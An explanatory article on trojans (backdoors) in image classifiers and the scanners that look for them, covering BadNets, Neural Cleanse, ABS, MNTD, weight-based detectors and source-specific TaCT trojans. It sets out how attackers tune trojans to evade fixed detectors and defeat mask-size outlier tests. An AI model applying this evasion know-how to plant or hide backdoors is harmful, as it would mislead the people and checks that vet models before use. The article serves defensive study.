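# How trojaned neural networks evade trigger-inversion and model-level scanners

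## Trojans, triggers and the job of a scanner

A trojan is hidden behaviour that makes a trained neural network give an output an attacker chose in advance when a particular signal, the trigger, is present in the input. Without the trigger, the network works as its user expects. Much of the literature calls trojans backdoors. A trojan scanner is a program that examines a trained network before it is used and classifies it as trojaned or clean. Most research on trojan attacks and scanners concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list.

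### A stop sign with a yellow square

In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trojaned a network that sorts photographs of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trojaned version reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign carries a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. As *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes, the attacker adds a few photographs of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data, each labelled as a speed-limit sign, and the network learns this association while learning to classify the other signs.

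The trojaned network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with squares on them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the trojan. When Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The averages obscure a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%. Accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. Someone with the untrojaned network might have noticed the difference, but a customer doesn't have that network for comparison. Lower accuracy is also not a reliable sign of a trojan. When the trigger was a picture of a flower instead of the square, the trojaned network averaged 90.2% on clean pictures, slightly better than the untrojaned one.

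In this example, the yellow square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target label (the output the attacker wants) and "stop" is the source class (the true class of the input that carries the trigger). A trigger can also be a faint pattern blended over the whole image, a colour filter or a slight warping of the image. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds in its glossary that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would notice the odd behaviour and grow suspicious.

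In symbols, let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input with true label $y$, and $T(x)$ the same input with the trigger applied. A trojaned classifier aims at

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(T(x)) = \phi(y),$$

where $\phi$ gives the attacker's label for each true label. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, distinguish the attacks by the form of $\phi$. In an all-to-one attack every triggered input goes to a single target $t$, so $\phi(y) = t$. In an all-to-all attack each class has its own target, for instance the next label in the list. A source-specific attack sends one chosen class to one chosen target.

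The attack success rate (ASR) measures how reliably the trigger works. Over a test set $D$ it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f(T(x)) = \phi(y)\}|}{|D|}.$$

For the yellow square, with $D$ restricted to stop signs, the ASR is the 90.3% given above. Papers differ on whether $D$ should include inputs that already belong to the target class. Popovic and colleagues include them, so in an all-to-one attack on ten equally common classes, a perfect clean classifier that ignores the trigger would still score 10%. The choice matters little once the ASR is close to 100%, and Popovic and colleagues note that most attacks require more than 95%. Such a high ASR helps a scanner, because a search might find a change that reliably flips the answer on almost any input.

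### What the buyer holds

Gu and colleagues describe a user who either pays a trainer to produce a network or downloads one from a public repository. The user receives a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network does. The user then tests the network on a validation set, which is made up of labelled examples set aside for testing, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough.

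This test misses the trojan because no picture in the validation set carries the trigger. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in one corner as the trigger and tried all 90 combinations of source and target digit. The trojaned networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a trojan, and sometimes it was lower.

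Adapting the network to a new task does not reliably remove the trojan either. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned US sign classifier and retrained its final layers on Swedish signs, as a customer might. The retrained classifier was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. An untrojaned classifier retrained in the same way was 72.7% accurate on clean signs and 70.2% accurate on signs with the trigger.

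Below, the buyer has the weights and perhaps a few clean inputs, but not the training data or the trigger. Popovic and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a developer must decide before deployment and can run the model but not look inside it. The developer also has only one model and cannot train others for comparison. Some scanners work under these constraints, but others need the weights, usually to compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input. In Gu and colleagues' account, the attacker trains the model and is free to alter the training data, change the training procedure or write the weights by hand.

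### Where a scanner fits among the defences

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they inspect data, inputs or the model.

A defender can filter the training data for poisoned examples, such as the mislabeled stop signs with squares on them. NIST reports that this works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and less well against stealthy poisoning. The buyer can't filter the data because the seller kept it. An attacker who edits the weights directly also leaves no poisoned examples to find.

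Run-time screening checks each input as it arrives. STRIP, for instance, mixes the incoming picture with other pictures and treats a prediction that stays the same as a sign that a trigger is overriding everything else. A large advantage of run-time screening is that the trigger is present in the input during an attack. The drawback is that detection comes only once the attack is under way, when a car could already be approaching a junction. Popovic and colleagues argue that the developer of a safety-critical system cannot wait for an attack on a user before learning that the model is bad.

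A model-level scanner judges the whole model without seeing any triggered input. It has to infer from the weights, or from the model's responses to clean or artificial inputs, whether a trigger exists. Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known scanners, searches for a small input change that forces a given label. Model-level scanning is the only one of these defences available to someone who has just the model. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI, a US government research programme, concentrated on it for that reason, because many organisations take models from vendors or open repositories and never see how they were made.

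### Trojans, adversarial examples and plain mistakes

An adversarial example is an input modified so that an untampered network gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker finds the weakness after training and has to use whatever pattern exploits it, whereas the maker of a trojan picks the pattern in advance and can pick an inconspicuous one.

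Trojans and adversarial examples differ in origin, but a scanner can examine only the finished network. A universal adversarial pattern fools the network on many different inputs, so it behaves much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues concede that when a detector finds a patch that causes strong misclassification, it may have found either a trojan or an adversarial example.

Ordinary errors cause similar trouble. The clean traffic-sign network misclassified about one stop sign in ten. Reese and colleagues found that a network that consistently misclassifies one category can be hard to tell from a trojaned one, even though its errors need no trigger and show up in validation. To keep these cases apart, the TrojAI evaluators trained their test networks to be as accurate as possible and reasonably robust to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major issue throughout the programme.

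Part of this is a disagreement about what a scanner is for. Popovic and colleagues hold that any trigger with a high attack success rate is a vulnerability, whether planted or accidental. That view is sensible for a buyer who only wants a safe classifier, but it works less well for one who wants to know whether the supplier is honest. Benchmarks generally score scanners on whether they detect planted triggers, so a scanner is marked wrong if it finds a real but accidental weakness in an honestly trained network.

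### Scoring a scanner

Most scanners compute a suspicion score for each model and flag the model if the score exceeds a threshold. A false positive is a clean model that the scanner flags, and a false negative is a trojaned model that it passes. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

To compare scanners without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models flagged as the threshold moves. The area has a direct reading. If $s$ is the suspicion score, then, ties aside,

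$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(\text{random trojaned model}) > s(\text{random clean model})\big).$$

A perfect scanner scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. A score well below 50% is also informative. At 0%, the scanner ranks every trojaned model as less suspicious than every clean one, so reversing the ranking would separate them perfectly.

A buyer with one model can't choose a threshold from a high AUROC alone, so error rates at a stated threshold are often more useful. Yu and colleagues' scanner feeds random noise into the last part of a network and looks for a label that comes up too strongly. It caught 99.03% of more than 6,000 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of more than 700 clean ones.

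### Three meanings of "evades"

A paper's claim that a trojan evades detection may mean that it evades one fixed detector, which the attacker knew about and which did not change in response. It may also mean that the trojan still evades detection after the defender retrains the detector on examples of the new attack, or that it evades detectors the attacker never saw while building it.

Beating a fixed detector is by far the weakest of these achievements. A detector reduces a network to a few measurements, and an attacker can adjust the network's many weights until those measurements look normal. This does nothing to make the rest of the network look normal, and the adjustment may itself leave a trace. In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) lowered one detector's AUROC from 99.8% to 0% on handwritten digits and from 97.8% to 0% on small colour photographs, but retraining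 the detector brought it back to 62.3% and 88.3%.

A competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), shows how all three meanings differ. Entrants had to submit 200 trojaned digit classifiers, each with an ASR above 97%, that would get past three detectors. Two of the detectors were fixed, and entrants drove their AUROC below 50%, so reversing the scores would have detected the trojans at better than chance. The third, MNTD, is a classifier that judges a network by its outputs on a set of queries. The organisers trained it on the submitted trojans themselves, but it still performed at chance level against the winning entries.

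That strong result did not carry over to detectors of a different design. For the final round, the organisers used one of the top evasion methods to produce new trojaned networks and mixed them with an equal number of clean ones. MNTD scored 49.8%. Two teams' new detectors scored 100%, and one of these used a classifier that works directly on the weights. Retraining had changed how MNTD classified networks from their outputs on its queries, but it could not give MNTD access to evidence in the weights. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that evading existing detectors is "not a strong assurance" of evading all possible ones.

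The perfect scores should not reassure a buyer too much. A classifier that works on weights has to learn from labelled clean and trojaned networks, and a buyer who has downloaded a single model has no other examples of that attacker's work. If the buyer relies on a published scanner, the attacker can test the model against the same scanner before releasing it, and only needs to evade that fixed detector.

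The value of a passed scan depends on how often the scanner misses the kind of trojan that an informed attacker would use. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred models on a repository is trojaned and that Yu and colleagues' error rates apply. A model that passes then has about one chance in 10,000 of being trojaned. If instead every trojan on the repository came from someone who had tuned it to pass this scanner, the chance would be slightly over one in a hundred, no better than before the scan, although the buyer would see the same verdict.

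## How the main scanners reach a verdict

Scanners differ in what they treat as evidence of a trojan. Some use trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that forces a given label, then checks whether that change is suspiciously small or effective. Others are trained on examples of clean and trojaned networks to tell them apart, using either the networks' outputs on chosen inputs or their weights. An attacker evades a scanner by building a trojan that doesn't produce the evidence the scanner checks for.

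### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse is a trigger-inversion scanner for image classifiers. To make a clean network classify every picture as a speed-limit sign, one has to change the pictures a great deal, because the change must outweigh the real features of stop signs, warning signs and everything else. In a trojaned network, a small yellow square might be enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), express this as an inequality. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest change that sends all inputs to label $i$, and let $|T|$ be the size of a trigger planted for label $t$. Then

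$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_i .$$

The left-hand part holds if the trigger works on every input, because $\delta_t$ is then the minimum over a set of changes that includes the trigger. The right-hand part relies on the assumptions that the attacker chose a small trigger to avoid notice and that clean labels take large changes to reach.

The scanner takes each label $t$ in turn and searches for a pattern $d$ and a mask $m$. The pattern is an image with a colour at every pixel. The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original there. Stamping them on a picture $x$ gives $(1-m)\odot x + m\odot d$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Over a set $X$ of clean pictures, the scanner minimises

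$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} -\log p_t\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot d\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to label $t$, so the first term falls as this probability rises for the stamped pictures. The second term penalises large masks, because $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries. Without this penalty, the search could paint a speed-limit sign over the whole picture. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the stamp makes the network label more than 99% of the clean pictures as $t$.

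The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every entry of the mask and pattern slightly in the direction that lowers the total. The mask takes fractional values because it changes in these small steps, although a real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't. The scanner needs the model's weights to compute the gradients.

The result is one mask size $s_t$ for each label. The scanner then looks for a label whose mask is unusually small, using the anomaly index

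$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{med}(s)|}{1.4826\times \mathrm{med}_j\,|s_j-\mathrm{med}(s)|},$$

where "med" is the median over all labels. The factor 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of standard deviations, because the median distance from the median in a normal distribution is about 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. The scanner flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

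Suppose a network with ten labels yields mask sizes of 20, 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 79.5, 7.5, 4.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and the median of those is 4.0. The first label's index is 79.5/(1.4826 × 4.0), or about 13.4. The label with the next smallest mask has an index of about 1.3. The scanner therefore classifies the network as trojaned and gives the first label as the target.

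The scanner uses medians because one outlier barely moves them. The mean of the same ten mask sizes is 92 and their standard deviation is 24.4, so the first label's mask is 2.95 standard deviations below the mean. With ten labels, that distance can never exceed 3 standard deviations, however small the mask, because the outlier also inflates the standard deviation.

Real networks give narrower margins than this example. Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2.

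The threshold has a weaker basis than those results suggest. Wang and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a value above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but this treats each label separately and assumes a normal distribution. Under that assumption, about 2.3% of labels would fall more than two standard deviations below the median by chance, or about one label in a classifier of 43 traffic signs and 29 in a classifier of 1,283 faces. The clean networks had fewer such labels, so their mask sizes probably have a thinner lower tail than a normal distribution. In the trojaned classifier of 1,283 faces, however, the scanner flagged 23 untargeted labels along with the real target.

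The recovered pattern doesn't have to match the planted one. For a digit classifier with a 4×4 white square as its trigger, the scanner found a mask in the same corner with a size of 12, compared with 16 for the original. For a face classifier with a trigger of about 3,500 pixels, it found a mask less than a tenth as large in a different part of the image. The search is easier because the trojan responds to many patterns besides the true trigger, and the scanner has to find only one of them.

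Running a separate search for every label is slow. Scanning the face classifier, which has 1,283 labels, took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by running every search briefly, then finishing only the 100 with the smallest provisional masks and another 100 chosen at random for comparison.

A larger trigger can defeat the method. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels in 32×32 images of traffic signs. Once the square exceeded 14×14, the target's mask was about as large as the other labels' masks and the index fell below 2. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces. They attribute the difference to the number of labels, because reaching a clean label takes larger changes when there are more labels.

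Other groups had less success with Neural Cleanse. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On one type of network, it detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image and none that covered more than 6%. The outcome also depended on the search's random starting point. When the target label was "airplane", the search recovered something like the planted yellow rectangle in 60% of runs and a shape resembling a wing in the other 40%.

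Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, measured an AUROC of 92% for Neural Cleanse on digits but only 54% on CIFAR-10, even though their patch triggers covered at most 2.4% of the image. Their CIFAR-10 networks were only about 61% accurate. Perhaps small changes could push such weak classifiers towards clean labels too, so the target would not stand out. Both groups were presenting rival scanners and had less reason to get the best results from Neural Cleanse, but the gap between digits and photographs is too large to dismiss.

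### Refinements of the search

Several scanners keep this plan but search differently. TABOR adds further penalties to the objective, such as for scattered or oversized patterns, to steer the search away from changes that fool the network but don't resemble a planted trigger. K-Arm saves time on networks with many labels by repeatedly choosing the labels whose searches look most promising. PixelBackdoor searches directly for the change at each pixel, without a separate mask and pattern.

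*DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, replaces the separate searches with a single generator, a second neural network that produces candidate triggers. It first reconstructs substitute training pictures by adjusting inputs until the model under test confidently assigns them to each class. It then trains the generator $G$ so that, for a label $t$ and random noise $z$, adding $G(z,t)$ to these pictures makes the model classify them as $t$. Training penalizes changes larger than a chosen limit. The verdict again comes from an outlier test with a threshold of 2, but the spread is computed only from labels whose changes are smaller than the median.

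DeepInspect needs no clean data, which is its advantage for a buyer. Chen and colleagues report no errors in a small test of five trojaned models and their clean counterparts. They describe the method as black-box, meaning it uses only the model's output probabilities. However, training a generator against a model normally requires gradients through that model, so a buyer without the weights would probably have to estimate the gradients.

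### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts with the network's neurons, the internal units that each output a number, called an activation, for a given input. Liu and colleagues reason that if one trigger is to override every kind of picture, training will tend to tie it to one or a few neurons that raise the target label's score whatever else the picture contains.

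To find such a neuron, ABS runs a clean picture through the network, varies the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records how the output for each label changes. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture. Raising it to about 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which is enough to change the network's answer. The same peak should appear from any starting picture, so ABS can work with one clean picture per label.

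Let $Z_t(x)$ be the network's ordinary output for label $t$ on picture $x$, and let $Z_t(v;n,x)$ be the output after setting neuron $n$ to activation $v$. ABS computes

$$e_{n,t}=\min_{x:\,y\neq t}\Big[\max_v Z_t(v;n,x)-Z_t(x)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the true label of $x$. This is the neuron's power to raise label $t$ on the picture where it works least well. Taking the minimum removes neurons that matter only for some pictures. ABS then ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest values of $e_{n,t}$, because a neuron for an ordinary feature often lifts several labels that share it.

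A suspicious neuron is only a candidate, because ABS set its activation by hand and there may be no real input that produces that value. ABS therefore runs its own trigger inversion on each of the ten best candidates, searching for a small masked pattern that raises the neuron's activation while leaving the rest of the layer nearly unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that this search usually fails for ordinary neurons, because the same parts of an image activate several of them together. To detect triggers that are simple colour filters, ABS can also search for a transformation that computes each new pixel from the original pixel and the maximum, minimum and average of its surroundings.

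ABS finally stamps the recovered pattern on clean images held out from the search and counts how many the model then classifies as the target label. It classifies the model as trojaned if this success rate is an outlier among the rates for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Unlike Neural Cleanse, which requires every candidate trigger to succeed and compares their sizes, ABS limits the trigger's size and compares success rates.

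Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models. The patterns it recovered succeeded on at least 90% of pictures for almost all the trojaned models, with a low of 77% for one traffic-sign detector. The highest rate for a clean model was 80%, on CIFAR-10. That model's pattern looked like antlers and exploited a natural weakness that made the model classify other pictures as "deer".

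A comparison of ABS with Neural Cleanse on one type of CIFAR-10 network gives detection rates of 98% for ABS and 67% for Neural Cleanse, but the two figures measure different things. The ABS figure is the average success rate of its recovered patterns, while the Neural Cleanse figure is the share of trojaned models it identified.

A more realistic trial used 30 classifiers from a public repository, with no record of whether any contained a trojan. In one age classifier, the recovered pattern caused 88% of test pictures to be classified in the 25–32 age group. The highest rate among the 14 other age classifiers was 57%. Liu and colleagues called the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", which is about as much as a scanner can establish without a record to check against.

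ABS also depends on one neuron being enough to expose the trojan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail if several neurons had to act together. Searching over groups of neurons is possible, but the number of combinations grows very quickly.

### Meta-classifiers: MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns

A meta-classifier such as MNTD classifies a network as clean or trojaned from its outputs on a few fixed inputs, without trying to recover the trigger. The defender first trains shadow models, which are example networks for the same task, some clean and some deliberately trojaned.

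For MNTD, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models for each task. To cover many possible attacks, they drew the triggers at random from a family of the form

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\big((1-\alpha)\,d+\alpha\,x\big).$$

This is the Neural Cleanse stamp with a transparency parameter $\alpha$ added. Setting $\alpha=0$ with a small mask gives an opaque patch, while a high $\alpha$ with a mask over the whole image gives a faint overlay.

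Let $g_1,\dots,g_n$ be the shadow models, with $b_i=1$ if $g_i$ is trojaned and $b_i=0$ if it is clean. Let $q_1,\dots,q_k$ be the inputs, or queries, that the defender will put to every network. The answers form one long list of numbers,

$$R(g)=\big[\,g(q_1),\,g(q_2),\,\dots,\,g(q_k)\,\big],$$

and a small classifier $h$ turns the list into a suspicion score. MNTD learns the queries and the classifier together by minimising

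$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h(R(g_i)),\,b_i\big),$$

where $L$ measures classification error. The queries start as random noise, and gradient descent adjusts them until the answers separate the two groups as well as possible. With ten queries and ten labels, the classifier works from just 100 numbers. This training uses gradients through the shadow models, which belong to the defender. The network under test only has to answer the ten queries.

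MNTD's average AUROC was above 97% across tests on images, speech, electricity readings and film reviews. Preparing it for one digit task took about 14 hours, after which each scan took under three milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues gave the defender 2% of the training data, so the clean shadow models were only 39% accurate, but the meta-classifier still worked on the stronger networks it had to scan.

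In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same objective, with an added penalty that keeps the queries smooth. They suggest that each learned pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a trojaned network is likely to react to something in it. Their shadow models contained source-specific trojans, and the test networks had triggers that were absent from training. Ten patterns gave an AUROC of about 100% on digits and CIFAR-10, and 90% and 96% on two types of traffic-sign network. Learning the queries made a large difference on the traffic-sign networks, where ten images of random noise gave only 54% and 58%.

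The patterns also beat a baseline that Kolouri and colleagues call Neural Cleanse. Their version assumes a known trigger size and drops the mask penalty, so its results are a poor guide to how the original would have performed.

Both methods depend on the example networks they learn from, and this is their weak point. When Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on clean shadow models alone, its AUROC fell to 50% or below on film reviews and on digits with a faint overlay. Litmus patterns learned from 7×7 triggers scored 83% on networks with 5×5 triggers, and 80% in the reverse case. MNTD scored between 81% and 90% on pictures of cats and dogs when tested on types of network missing from its training.

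Some larger differences between the shadow models and the scanned network hurt detection surprisingly little. MNTD was trained only on trojans that came from poisoned training data, but it scored 99% on CIFAR-10 networks whose trojans an attacker had added after ordinary training. A trojaned network evidently doesn't have to match the shadow models closely to be detected, but a buyer can't know in advance which differences matter.

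### Reading the weights

Some detectors never run the network. They rely on the fact that planting a trojan changes the weights, and they learn from labelled examples what those changes look like. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI detector that summarises each layer by simple statistics, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and passes these to a standard classifier. Other features describe the layer's weights as a matrix. One of them is the stable rank,

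$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\cdots$ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A large change to the weights along a single direction lowers this number.

Comparing raw weights position by position is harder, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights into and out of a layer, $\phi$ is the function that each neuron applies, and $P$ is any reordering of the neurons, then

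$$W_2\,\phi(W_1x)=(W_2P^{\top})\,\phi(PW_1x).$$

Reordering the neurons within a network's layers moves its weights without changing its behavior. A detector can use the weights' averages and singular values, which stay the same under reordering. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) instead sorts the weights within each layer before giving them to a logistic regression, which multiplies each sorted value by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. In its experiments on pictures of clothing, sorting was especially important for networks trained from random starting weights. If the networks all began as copies of one public model, a detector can subtract that model's weights and examine only what later training changed.

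These detectors are fast but work less well on large networks. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network has spare capacity, so a trojan can consist of many tiny changes that are hard to tell from ordinary variation. They add another possible cause, which is that larger networks yield more features, so the detector needs more training examples. Across seven TrojAI rounds on different tasks, the statistics-based detector's AUROC ranged from 72% to 99%.

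Scanners that judge a network by its weights also return only a suspicion score, with no candidate trigger that a buyer could use to demonstrate the problem to the supplier. With Neural Cleanse or ABS, the buyer can stamp the recovered pattern on some images and show that the network misclassifies them.

### Six assumptions behind a verdict

Each scanner depends on some of the following assumptions.

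1. One trigger works on almost any input. Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and ABS need this because they look for a single change that succeeds on pictures from many classes. Meta-classifiers can do without it if their shadow models include source-specific trojans, as those of Kolouri and colleagues did.

2. The trigger is small in the space that the scanner searches. Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect depend on this most, since size is their evidence. A colour filter may be simple to describe, but it alters every pixel and so requires a large mask. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, criticise earlier inversion methods for missing such changes of style. ABS can search for simple filters as well as patches, but not for complicated transformations.

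3. The trojan affects few labels. Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect need this because they look for an outlier among the labels. If more than half the labels were targets, the median mask would itself belong to a target. ABS depends on it less, since its final test compares neurons.

4. Near-misses also work, so a gradient leads to the trigger. Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and the confirming step of ABS all need this. If a half-correct pattern raised the target's probability no more than a random one did, gradient descent would have nothing to follow. (On language models the search is harder still, because words can't change gradually as pixels can.) MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns need a weaker version: their queries are unlikely to contain the exact trigger, so the trojan must leave some trace in the network's answers to other inputs.

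5. Trojaned models resemble those the detector learned from. This is the central assumption of MNTD, Universal Litmus Patterns and the weight detectors. Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and ABS don't learn from example models, so they don't need it.

6. The file scanned is the model that will run. Every scanner needs this. If a buyer compresses or fine-tunes a network after the scan, the weights in use are ones that the scanner never examined. When Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on trojans that appear only after fine-tuning, they fine-tuned the networks first and scanned the result.

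## Trojans limited to some source classes or spread over many labels

Neural Cleanse flags a network when one label is much easier to reach than the others. A source-specific trojan can evade this test because its trigger works on only one or a few classes, so no small pattern moves every picture to the target, and the target looks as hard to reach as any other label. A trojan with many targets, such as an all-to-all trojan, can also evade it, because the trigger masks it finds for them may all be about the same size, so none is an outlier.

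The Neural Cleanse paper (Wang et al.) calls a source-specific trojan a partial backdoor. For example, a yellow square might make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign but have no effect on how it classifies a warning sign.

### Why a source-specific trojan produces a large mask

Let $\delta_{s\to t}$ be the size of the smallest change that sends pictures of class $s$ to label $t$. Neural Cleanse looks for $\delta_t$, the smallest change that sends pictures of every class there. A pattern that works on every class must also work on the class that is hardest to move, so

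$$\delta_t \;\ge\; \max_{s\neq t}\,\delta_{s\to t}.$$

A trigger $T$ planted for source class $a$ guarantees only that $\delta_{a\to t}\le |T|$. In a classifier of 43 traffic signs, the search must also move 41 other classes to the target without help from the trojan, so the resulting mask is about as large as the mask for an ordinary label.

Taking all the poisoned training pictures from one class is not enough to make a trojan source-specific. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did this with traffic signs, and the trigger still sent 54.6% of pictures from all classes to the target. It also worked on 98.7% of random images that showed no traffic sign. The network had learned the trigger as a shortcut that hardly depended on the rest of the picture, and Neural Cleanse can find such shortcuts. In a separate test on five networks, the target's mask shrank as the trigger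 worked on a larger share of pictures, and the mask stood out once the trigger worked on half of them.

Tang and colleagues' targeted contamination attack (TaCT) removes the shortcut by adding cover images to the training data, which are pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. To classify them correctly, the network has to learn to respond to the trigger only when features of the source class are also present. With a few cover images, the trigger worked on 97.0% of source-class pictures and 12.1% of pictures from other classes. Adding more cover images reduced the rate for other classes to 4.7% and left the source-class rate about the same. Accuracy on clean pictures was as good as in an untrojaned network.

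Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,376 of these networks, 32 for each possible target label. The scanner flagged 89 of the target labels (6.5%) and 3,096 of the 57,792 other labels (5.4%). It flagged an average of 2.3 labels per network, so a buyer who looked only at the overall verdict might have rejected many of the networks. But the flags were almost unrelated to the trojan, and clean networks might have been rejected just as often.

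A different threshold would not have helped. Neural Cleanse would have had to flag 95.3% of the clean labels to catch 95% of the target labels, which is no better than guessing. For trojans that work on every class, it would have had to flag 9.4% of the clean labels. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports a similar failure with a single source-target pair, where Neural Cleanse picked out labels 0, 1 and 2 instead of the target, label 7.

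TaCT also weakened two defences that don't compare mask sizes. At a threshold that caught 95% of TaCT networks trained on CIFAR-10, ABS also flagged 64.3% of clean ones. ABS relies on a single neuron to expose the trojan, but Tang and colleagues suggest that several may be involved and that they respond partly to the source class. STRIP screens inputs at run time by mixing each picture with others. When set to catch 95% of triggered pictures, it had a false-alarm rate of 1.8% on ordinary traffic-sign trojans and 75.4% on TaCT. Mixing blurs the features of the source class, and the TaCT trigger doesn't work without them.

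### SCAn: looking for two groups within one class

Tang and colleagues' own detector, SCAn, examines representations, the lists of numbers that a network's next-to-last layer produces for each picture. It models the representation of a picture labelled $t$ as

$$r=\mu_t+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_t$ is common to the class and $\varepsilon$ covers variation such as lighting and pose. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class, so it can estimate the normal spread from clean pictures of all classes together.

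If some pictures labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs with a trigger, their representations should centre on a different point from those of genuine speed-limit signs. TaCT brings the two groups close enough together to defeat simple clustering. SCAn instead splits each class into the two groups that fit best and measures how much better they explain the representations $R_t$ than a single group does:

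$$J_t = 2\log\frac{P(R_t\mid\text{two groups})}{P(R_t\mid\text{one group})}.$$

It then flags labels with an unusually high $J_t$, using the same kind of median-based index as Neural Cleanse but with a threshold of about 7.4.

At a threshold that caught 95% of TaCT's target classes, SCAn wrongly flagged only 0.15% of clean classes on traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10.

SCAn can find a second group only if it has triggered pictures to examine. These can come from the poisoned training data or from inputs that arrive during an attack. In the latter case, Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 triggered pictures to be reliable. SCAn is therefore useful to someone who trains a network on data from outside sources, but it can't establish that a downloaded model is free of trojans before the model is used.

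### Searching every pair of classes

A buyer who has only the model can search for $\delta_{s\to t}$ directly, using clean pictures from one source class at a time. Wang and colleagues proposed this extension themselves and used it to detect a source-specific trojan in a digit classifier. A model with $K$ classes requires $K(K-1)$ searches, which is 90 for ten classes, 1,806 for 43 and 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

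Wang and colleagues suggested that a divide-and-conquer method could reduce the computation. Tang and colleagues doubt it, because Neural Cleanse rarely finds a TaCT trojan when it searches over many source classes together, and testing the classes in groups would have the same problem.

Pairwise scanning also produces more false alarms. In a clean network, a pattern that moves every class to one label is usually large, but a small pattern may be enough to move one class to another that resembles it. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) applied a plain outlier test to the trigger sizes for all class pairs in CIFAR-10 networks. The test flagged every trojaned network and all ten clean ones.

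*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces K-Arm, which reduces both computation and false alarms. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to keep playing. K-Arm treats each source-target pair as a machine and each short round of trigger inversion as a play.

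K-Arm first screens the source-target pairs, keeping $(s,t)$ only if label $t$ ranks in the top quarter of the network's outputs for at least 90% of clean images of class $s$. Shen and colleagues reason that training on poisoned data links the source class's ordinary features to the target label, which raises the target's score somewhat even without the trigger.

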